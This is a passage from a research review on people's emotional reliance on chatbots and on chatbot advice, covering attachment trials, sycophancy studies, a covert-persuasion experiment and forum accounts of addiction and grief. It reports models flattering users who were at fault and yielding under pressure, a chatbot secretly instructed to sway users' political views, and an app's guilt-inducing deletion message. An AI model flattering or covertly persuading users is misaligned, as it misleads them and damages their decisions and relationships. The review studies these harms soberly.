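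Some evidence suggests that people start confiding in chatbots without intending to. An analysis of a Reddit community devoted to AI companions found that many members had not been looking for one. But people who join such a community have already become attached, so their accounts can't show how many others mentioned a personal frustration to a chatbot without becoming attached. The open group in the 28-day trial provides better evidence because nobody told its members to have personal conversations. Only 9.6 percent of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1 percent in the personal group, yet their preference for AI rose almost as much. Either a few such conversations are enough to raise that preference, or something else about talking freely to ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in it.

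### Models that researchers tuned to seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's manner contributes to attachment by precisely varying one model's warmth. Kirk led the work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and shifted the model along it as it wrote:

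new numbers = old numbers + λ × v

Here v is the direction, called a steering vector, and λ is the dose. At a λ of 1, the model was intensely friendly, talked about itself and claimed human experiences. At −1, it was cold and formal. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a role set by a system prompt, but can't so easily undo a change to its internal numbers.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person would discuss emotional or political matters, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. About 89 percent of participants completed the trial, far more than in the ChatGPT study. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

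The design draws on a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The trial showed something faintly similar. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown fonder of the cold ones.

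Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and faster with the warm models. Averaged over the month, people who used warm models scored six points higher on this measure and about six points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. But much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a craving that had built up over the month.

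The researchers also let people say goodbye to the model, which took extra time. About 44 percent did, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But on average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other models.

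Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23 percent, wanting had risen while liking fell, a pattern the paper describes as a signal of dependency formation. That share means little on its own, because sorting people by two noisy trends would put many in this category even if the trends were pure chance. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who both used a warm model and talked about emotional matters.

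None of this had a clear effect on mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was zero, and the data rule out a difference much larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Social health, a score that combined loneliness with social connection, did not differ significantly either. The warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

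People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was slightly better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that emotional conversations used up time without doing harm. This is only a reasonable guess, because people were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation group.

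Three other findings from the trial matter for the argument about path dependence. A single conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, so the preferences that Shi and colleagues recorded after five minutes may fade quickly. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models (λ of 0.5), and the most extreme ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.3, so ordinary products were already close to the level that produced the most attachment. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, which counts against another proposal in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a legal limit on how much chatbots may remember between emotional conversations.

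### Whether chatbots displace other people

A chatbot could take up time someone used to spend with friends, even if it left their mood unchanged. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this by following Character.AI users for about a year. People who used chatbots more intensively at the end of the year spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

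The links are weak. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 less in-person contact, and a difference of one standard deviation in contact was associated with a difference of about 0.14 in well-being. The product, 0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02, is the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through in-person contact. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how people felt at the start, but they measured in-person contact only at the end, at the same time as chatbot use. The results therefore can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or whether people who already had less in-person contact, for example because they had moved to a new town, used Character.AI more.

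Of 1,182 users in the first survey, only 439 answered the second, mostly because the others had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who answered both had used chatbots less intensively at the start and reported lower well-being than those who dropped out. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots, so reliance doesn't always grow over a year. Across all 439, heavier users at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship later, whatever their original reason for using them, which fits the idea that people drift into emotional use.

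A study in *Psychology & Marketing* by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria gives a more dramatic account of displacement. According to Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, it found that emotionally intelligent chatbots raised students' psychological well-being but lowered their social well-being, and that feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both effects. But the 167 students in the first experiment only read about a conversation with a chatbot, and the 350 in the second imagined one, some of them after watching a video in which the chatbot appeared in the room.

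These experiments were too short to affect anyone's friendships, so they show what students expect a warm chatbot to do to them, and perhaps what the students think the researchers expect. The study also collected comments from Replika users, one of whom wrote of being "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". That comment is better evidence that a chatbot can take time away from friends, though it can't show how often this happens.

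### Whether a changed preference is a harm

Participants in the five-minute experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so their preferences may have changed because they learned something. The same happens when someone tries a new café and goes back, and no one would call that a harm. A widow with nobody to call at three in the morning benefits if she can talk to a chatbot as well as the people she knows.

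The decline in preference for humans is harder to dismiss. In the 28-day trial, people could tick both a chatbot and a human, so nobody had to drop one to add the other. Yet the share of the personal group who included a human fell by ten percentage points. At the end, 72 percent of that group still included a human, more than chose a chatbot.

Personal conversations changed whom people said they would turn to, but in the same trial the topic of conversation had no significant effect on how much they socialised with real people. People's answers may have little bearing on what they do, or the effect on their social lives may have been small or needed more than four weeks to appear. A measure of socialising might also miss a change, because a person can see her friends as much as before but confide in them less.

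Confiding in someone does more than relieve a feeling. If the widow tells her sister about the night she waited too long to call the ambulance, the sister learns how she is, may talk about her own grief, and is more likely to ring the next day. If she tells the chatbot instead, it may comfort her equally well, but none of this happens. The sister loses something too, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a questionnaire that only the widow fills in won't record that loss.

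On this evidence, a change in whom people prefer to turn to is better treated as a risk factor than as a harm in itself. It becomes a harm if it leads them to give up human contact that they value or will later need. No experiment has yet followed people long enough to measure how often that happens.

### What longer trials would have to measure

A longer trial would need to record whom people turned to. With participants' permission, researchers could count calls, messages and visits, and note which were about something personal. They could also ask a friend or relative whether the participant had become more distant. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three rounds of measurement, along with brief questionnaires in daily life or continuous records of use, because two surveys a year apart don't capture what happens in between.

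People who rely on chatbots may refuse to give them up for a year, so a group without any chatbot would be hard to maintain. Researchers could instead choose people at random and either limit their daily use or offer them regular conversations with another person. The limits would show whether long sessions cause the poor outcomes that Fang and colleagues found among heavy users. A planned week without the chatbot, with help available, would show whether people could manage without it. Researchers would also have to track people who quit, since they may include both those the chatbot helped least and those who no longer needed it.

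By the rule of thumb above, reliably detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 people in each group. Even with groups that large, an average can hide severe harm to a few people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, a trial the size of the 28-day one would include one or two such users.

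## Experiments on moral and personal advice

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether sacrificing one person to save five is right. They began a new conversation each time and changed only the wording. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they used these answers to test whether people follow moral advice that depends partly on chance.

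Each participant judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in ethics. In one version, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging, they read one of six answers written by ChatGPT, three for sacrificing one person to save five and three against. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

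In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to call it right than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice even changed which view the majority took. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the judgements people said they would have made on their own should have been similar across the groups. Instead, they differed according to which advice people had read. Participants had apparently adopted the chatbot's position and taken it for their own. A smaller share, 67 percent, thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

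The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, those who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, but it may have made the groups less comparable, and it kept the most attentive readers, who may be the most easily persuaded by an argument. The trolley dilemma was also hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences for changing their minds.

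*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in all. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it didn't change every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who worry a lot about making the wrong choice were more easily influenced by both advisers. This was unrelated to how much they trusted AI, which suggests that people can defer to a chatbot out of self-doubt as well as trust in AI.

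Later models answered more consistently. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two of OpenAI's 2024 models about each dilemma 1,000 times. GPT-4o favoured pulling the switch in 41.5 percent of its answers and opposed it in 30.7 percent, while o1-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, favoured it in 99.2 percent. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the stranger, but o1-mini did so 40.1 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and the study used only one wording per dilemma. Consistency also carries a risk, because a consistent adviser pushes everyone the same way instead of some people each way, and its next version may push them all in a different direction.

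### Why well-rated advice can be wrong

People often rate a chatbot's moral advice as highly as an expert's. In a 2025 study, Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice higher on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness, according to Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

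Since the raters in that study were laypeople, Meincke and colleagues tested whether specialists would be more critical. They took 20 dilemmas from the column and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example. Academics and clergy, business students, and members of the public then judged the advice without knowing who had written it. Average ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and Appiah. People who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4 in 57 percent of cases. The experts picked it in 55.5 percent, but only 11 of them had to choose, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

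In a second experiment, with 642 people, participants who saw only the dilemmas wanted advice from an AI in 27.4 percent of cases. Those who read both replies preferred GPT-4's in 46.8 percent of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7 percent when they were not. Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent as a sign that people become less averse to AI once they have seen how good its advice is. But the first group was choosing an adviser, while the others were choosing the more useful reply. The churchgoer could find a chatbot's answer more useful than her pastor's and still want to ask her pastor.

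These ratings don't measure whether the advice was right. Raters can see whether a reply is clear, kind and thorough, but not whether following it would wrong someone, and moral questions have no answer key. Style may explain part of the chatbots' success. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults, not knowing the source, rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that result to the models' writing style.

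In the trolley experiment, ChatGPT persuaded people both when it argued for the sacrifice and when it argued against it. The two positions can't both be right, so the persuasiveness of a reply gives its reader little reason to follow it.

Some faults are also invisible in a single reply. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a study in which language models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people do. Unlike people, they also showed a bias between the words "yes" and "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. A reader would have to ask the same question in several ways to notice. This doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice was worse than Appiah's, and the raters may have been correct to prefer it, but their high ratings can't establish that.

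### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The most thorough experiments on flattering advice concern quarrels like the unhappy husband's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = replies that approve ÷ (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

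On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers had an endorsement rate of 39 percent. The models' average was about 87 percent, or 48 points higher, if the paper's chart shows a difference in percentage points. The endorsement rate excludes replies that take no explicit side, and the typical model took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. On a third set of statements, which described harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47 percent.

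Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in all, on how such replies affect the people who receive them. They randomly assigned each participant to receive either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed the person's behaviour, or one that disapproved of it. The table gives the difference between the two groups on seven-point scales.

| What participants did | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
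|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict, believing that a person or an AI wrote it | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a past conflict of their own in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, where willingness to repair was about 10 percent lower after the sycophantic chat. People may be harder to sway about their own conflicts because they know more about them than a one-paragraph description could contain. In letters participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the flattering one.

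Neither a warm, humanlike style nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed these effects. But people thought better of a reply they attributed to a human and were more willing to return to its author. The source of a message therefore seems to matter more for comfort, as Rubin and colleagues found, than for influence. A label telling the husband that he is talking to software may make the conversation less consoling without making him more careful.

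The flattering model was also more popular. In the live chats and the first set of imagined conflicts, people rated its replies about 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They also rated it higher for capability and integrity. The researchers call this trust, although the ratings measure only how people judged the adviser's qualities, not whether anyone would be accountable for bad advice. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and the more objective they thought their adviser was, the more its flattery affected them.

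Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which suggests that they work by keeping the conversation about the user. The husband's chatbot could do this without saying anything false about his wife.

### Compared with getting no advice

These experiments compare approving advice with disapproving advice, and none had a group that received no advice. Suppose the husband rates himself at 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If a flattering chatbot leaves him at 5 and a critical one lowers him to 4, the experiment records a gap of one point. It records the same gap if flattery raises him to 6 and criticism leaves him at 5. Flattery leaves him worse off than no advice only in the second case. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply as a baseline but found that people often read it as approval.

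It's also unclear who was in the right in the live chats, since the researchers, like the chatbot, had only the participant's account. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts. Someone who had been too hard on himself might have been right to feel better about his behaviour.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who got no advice, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or judging a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their decision.

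The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted it would drive them apart. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it still didn't push people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it while still learning from the rest of the reply. On tasks with a correct answer, people did better after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

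The two sets of results are compatible. In an investment task, the chatbot has the full description of the problem and can point out something the user has missed. In a quarrel, the user has often missed the other person's side, which the chatbot doesn't have either. People also have less reason to defend their self-image when they divide up an imaginary portfolio than when they explain why they shouted at their wife. So the economic tasks are good evidence against a general claim that sycophantic advice makes people more extreme, but they don't show how it affects people in a marriage.

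Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which complicates the idea that the market rewards ever more flattery. People may prefer agreement to criticism, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and still find too much of it tiresome.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced. Whether newer models flatter less depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy in several recent models on older tests, such as whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. But on general requests for advice, one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user in 80 percent of replies, compared with 30 percent for human answers. That sample had only ten prompts, so the gap is suggestive at most.

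*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. A language model played a user who pushed for a particular answer over five messages, repeating the request or appealing to personal distress. A second model judged whether the chatbot had given way without good reason. Acknowledging the user's feelings or changing position in response to new evidence did not count as failure. The eight widely used models tested tended to yield. The test doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed. Instructing models to put accuracy first tended to make them cold, which would serve someone seeking consolation poorly.

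Greater general ability doesn't seem to make models less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models had not become more resistant to sycophancy even as their scores on scientific reasoning rose by 30 points. Adding simple instructions cut sycophancy by 61 percent in the category where the models were weakest. Conlon and Schwardmann compared first replies from 102 models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

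The score can even depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from the ordinary user interface with those from the programmers' interface, which many tests use. The husband could use part of its method, which is to present the same conflict twice, once from each side, and check whether the model sides with whoever is asking. If a chatbot tells both husband and wife that they are right, it has given at least one of them bad advice, so the test works without anyone deciding who is right.

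### Robot preachers

A machine in a religious role may influence people in unintended ways. Jackson and colleagues reported in 2023 that exposure to robot preachers undermined religious commitment, and Zheng and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to expect believers to be wary of AI. In the trolley experiment, the source of an argument hardly mattered. The source matters more in a sermon, perhaps because a sermon is partly testimony. A robot has no faith, and a congregation may care whether the preacher believes what is preached.

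This finding doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot on a phone. A robot preacher replaces a person, whereas a churchgoer who asks a chatbot about forgiveness at home still has her pastor, and religious people seem to use chatbots mainly as an additional adviser. Researchers could test the influence of religious chatbots directly by randomly offering members of a congregation either a chatbot or a study guide and tracking their prayer, attendance and contact with clergy. The accuracy of religious advice should be easier to check than that of moral advice in general, because a tradition's own teachers can at least compare a reply with its texts and judge whether it describes the tradition's teaching fairly.

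### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Even if one conversation can shift a moral judgement, the best test so far suggests that months of use don't reshape a person's outlook, at least on politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, some of whom had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

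Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom found an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those it did reach by dividing the overall effect by the extra share of people who heard the assigned argument:

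0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so having few openings can't be the whole explanation. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who encountered more remarks were no more persuaded. Some participants noticed, and those with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

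The experiment is a strong reason not to multiply the effect of one laboratory conversation by the number of conversations people have in a year. It is less reassuring about personal advice. The husband raises the subject of his marriage himself, discusses it at length and asks for a verdict, so his conversation looks more like the open conversation than the covert one. The covert chatbot also argued against what participants already thought, so they could notice the disagreement. Sycophantic chatbots support what the user already thinks, and participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues described that as objective.

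### From a changed opinion to a decision

Together, these experiments suggest that a chatbot has most influence when someone asks it a particular question, gets a clear answer and has little other information to weigh against it. Many requests for personal advice fit that description. But most of the experiments measured only opinions or intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann observed actual choices, though people made these minutes after the chat, in tasks the researchers had set.

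A chatbot may convince a husband that he is right without the conversation leading to divorce, because his wife may later tell him something that changes his mind. The effect of the chat may also fade. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was 0.10. The husband can still do lasting damage if he acts the same evening, and Claude's conversation records include people who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

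Researchers could take people who already ask chatbots about their relationships and randomly give half of them a version that asks how the other person would describe a quarrel. This would avoid the ethical problem of assigning a flattering chatbot to people who are about to leave a marriage. Six months later, researchers could ask both partners whether anyone had apologised, whether they were still together and whether either regretted what they had done. Answers from the partner who hadn't used the chatbot would be essential, because the one who had might report a good outcome only because they still believed what it had told them.

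## Personal accounts, clinical reports and lawsuits

The experiments on comfort and advice lasted two months at most, too short to show what a chatbot comes to mean to someone over a year or more. Long-term users have described this in questionnaires and on forums, and families have described it in court after something went terribly wrong.

### What regular users gain

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, asked 270 adults in 29 countries about times they had turned to ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. Their reasons included calming anxiety, getting over a breakup, having company, getting a possible diagnosis and hearing an outside opinion on a decision.

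Many users valued being able to talk without burdening anyone. One woman had talked about her breakup so often that she no longer wanted to bother her friends. A 20-year-old man wrote that ChatGPT had responded like someone who cared about the loss of his father, and that he opened up more because he didn't feel he was a burden. He also sensed that no real human was behind the messages, so his comfort didn't depend on mistaking the software for a person.

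Wanting to spare other people is a different motive from the fear of judgement that Shi and colleagues found, but it may also be based on a mistaken belief. Some of those friends might have been glad to listen, and the survey included only people who had decided not to ask them.

Other users found ChatGPT cold or were embarrassed to use it. A 23-year-old woman "felt like a loser" for talking to something that wasn't sentient. Luo and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help people avoid the stigma of asking for help but then leave them ashamed of having used it. Several people also disliked being told to see a doctor. Developers include this advice to protect users at risk, but a user who has just confided something painful may take it as a refusal to listen.

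Seventy-three percent of participants called ChatGPT helpful or very helpful, and only one person said it was no help at all. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the researchers excluded anyone who had used it for support only once or twice, including people who gave up because they found it useless. The earlier interview studies that *Generative Confidants* (2026) reviews also reported mostly good experiences, but their participants too were already using chatbots.

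The survey is better evidence of why people return than of how often they benefit. It also provides little evidence about heavy reliance, since only about 6 percent of participants used ChatGPT for support almost every day or more often.

### What people worry about on mental health forums

Forum posts are less favourable to AI. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) covers 5,126 posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support, drawn from 47 Reddit mental health communities. About 35 percent were positive, 22 percent were negative, and the rest were mostly neutral. Just over half of all posts mentioned a risk or limitation.

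This doesn't mean that chatbots harmed half of the people who posted. About 30 percent of the posts came from people asking for advice or about other users' experiences, and the language model that labelled the posts counted any mention of a drawback, such as a worry about privacy. People are also more likely to post on a mental health forum when something is troubling them.

Dependence was the most common concern, followed by worsening symptoms. Some posts describe how repeated reassurance can connect the two. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether a passing violent thought makes him dangerous. The chatbot tells him it doesn't, and he feels better for ten minutes. When the doubt returns he asks again, and each time he learns to deal with doubt by asking. A friend would eventually lose patience or notice what was happening, but a chatbot can answer the same question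 forty times in a night. Each answer might be kind and accurate, so a test that rates single replies would miss the problem.

Aghakhani and Rezapour also examined which experiences were associated with a positive view of AI. The association, measured by Cramér's V (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), was 0.93 for whether the AI had helped with a task such as reflection or coping, and 0.12 for whether the person felt a strong emotional bond with it.

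The first result is almost true by definition, because someone who writes that ChatGPT helped them cope has already written something positive about it. The second is more interesting, because people who felt close to a chatbot were not much more likely to be positive about it. Those who were negative despite a strong bond often described dependence. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, although a single post can't show how anyone's feelings changed.

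The paper's counts don't support Drexel University's (2026) announcement that most users in the study see AI as a supplement to human therapy. Of the 1,280 posts that compared the two, 639 described AI as worse than therapy, 478 as complementary and 163 as better.

In forum discussions quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people reminded each other that chatbots shouldn't replace professional care, and one wrote that Character.AI is "meant for roleplay and entertainment, not therapy".

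### People who call themselves addicted

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described themselves as addicted to chatbots. The research was led from the University of British Columbia. The "genie" is the idea that a chatbot gives people exactly what they want for almost no effort.

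Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55 percent reported that the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts, 32 percent that it interfered with other parts of life, and 23 percent that attempts to cut down had failed. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt.

The researchers identified three patterns and left about a third of the entries unclassified:

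| Pattern | Entries | What held people's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Fictional worlds and characters they could shape as they liked |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A bond with a chatbot they treated as a friend, partner or therapist |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | An endless supply of answers to their questions |

Loneliness came up often in the companion group. One person, who had moved away and gone for years without much kindness, wondered why people had refused to give what a robot was offering. The chatbot may have been both a relief and a reason to put off looking for company. Many people in the roleplay group had a history of excessive daydreaming, and chatbots made their fantasies more vivid.

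Some app features made leaving harder. Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". The company wrote that message, so it is clearer evidence of manipulation than a warm reply from a language model would be.

People who tried to quit reported that simply stopping or cutting down helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Hobbies and substitutes such as writing stories helped in 18 of 19 cases in the roleplay group. Making real connections helped all four people in the companion group who tried it and none of the three in the roleplay group.

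That last contrast is striking, but it rests on seven people. If four of them were going to benefit whatever their pattern, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. That would be moderately strong evidence if the researchers had made a single comparison, but they compared several strategies across three patterns, so one neat split could easily be luck.

Shen and colleagues present their findings as an answer to critics who doubt that chatbot addiction exists. The posts show that some people believe chatbots have damaged their work, sleep or relationships, and these people meet, or nearly meet, this report's definition of emotional overreliance. But the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so nearly everyone they found already saw their chatbot use as an addiction, and no clinician assessed them. Someone with untreated depression might also spend all day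 with a chatbot and call it addiction.

### Prayer, confession and mourning

Researchers have paid much less attention to people who use chatbots for prayer or confession. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied how people talk about AI in religious terms. In a 2020 article, *Blessed by the Algorithm*, she examined tweets by people who used that phrase when, for example, a platform had shown their work to a large audience. Some were plainly joking, but the phrase still describes a system nobody can see into as a power that grants favours. Singler's work suggests that people thought about AI this way before ChatGPT was released.

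In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI avatar of Jesus in a confessional for two months as an art project. According to The Guardian, more than 1,000 people talked to it, and about two thirds of the roughly 230 who gave feedback called it a spiritual experience. Visitors who were unmoved had less reason to leave feedback. The setting may also have mattered as much as the software, because people entering a confessional already expect something solemn.

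Religious chatbots also have more ordinary uses. KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, a 2025 podcast episode, describes tools based on the Quran, Hindu scriptures and Catholic teaching. These tools can find every passage on a subject within seconds, which helps people who already know the tradition and can judge the answer. The podcast also reports a Buddhist chaplain's objection that religious experiences with AI leave out other people. If the churchgoer who stayed away while her father was dying asks a chatbot about forgiveness, its answer may be sound, but nobody in her congregation will learn that she needed help.

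The evidence on grief is somewhat better. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots. Some had wanted a listener or a friend, and others had used the chatbot to simulate the person who had died. These uses are very different. A widow can tell a chatbot about her husband without confusion about who is answering, but a chatbot that writes as her husband would have to invent what he says.

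A single sentence from a chatbot can matter to someone who is grieving. Aghakhani and Rezapour describe a bereaved psychologist to whom ChatGPT wrote, "Some absences keep their shape." The sentence startled him because it came close to what he had been struggling to express. He was well qualified to judge whether it helped him, but we can't infer from his account how other mourners would react.

### When a chatbot changes or disappears

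A company can alter or close a chatbot that people have come to love. Soulmate, a companion app, shut down at the end of September 2023. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks of Syracuse University reported on 58 of its users. Some were barely affected, while others mourned as if a loved one had died. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

Changes to a chatbot's manner can have similar effects. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users were attached to, with the reportedly cooler and less flattering GPT-5. After protests, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but it withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

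In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who also led the experiments with Jessie, studied the first two changes. His team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

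These figures count posts rather than people. If a forum's negative posts increase from 13 to 53 a day while its other posts stay at 87, the negative share rises from 13 to 38 percent. This could happen because about four times as many people are unhappy or because the same people post about four times as often. The timing makes it hard to doubt that the updates caused the reaction, but the percentages can't show how many users were hurt.

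Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent of those about Replika and 15 percent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers measured language and didn't diagnose anyone. A user quoted in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) called the chatbot "mom" and used it to manage mental health problems, but lost that support when an update changed its replies.

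De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to the company's later decisions. The grief those decisions can cause is a relational harm, and it can occur without overreliance.

Both updates also had a protective purpose or effect. Replika's followed a regulator's concern for children, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Making a chatbot safer for future users may therefore hurt people who grew attached to the earlier version. Advance notice might help, since OpenAI had announced its update and the reaction was smaller than to Replika's, which came suddenly. But Replika users also tended to have more intimate relationships with their chatbots, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

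### How a chatbot's agreement can feed a delusion

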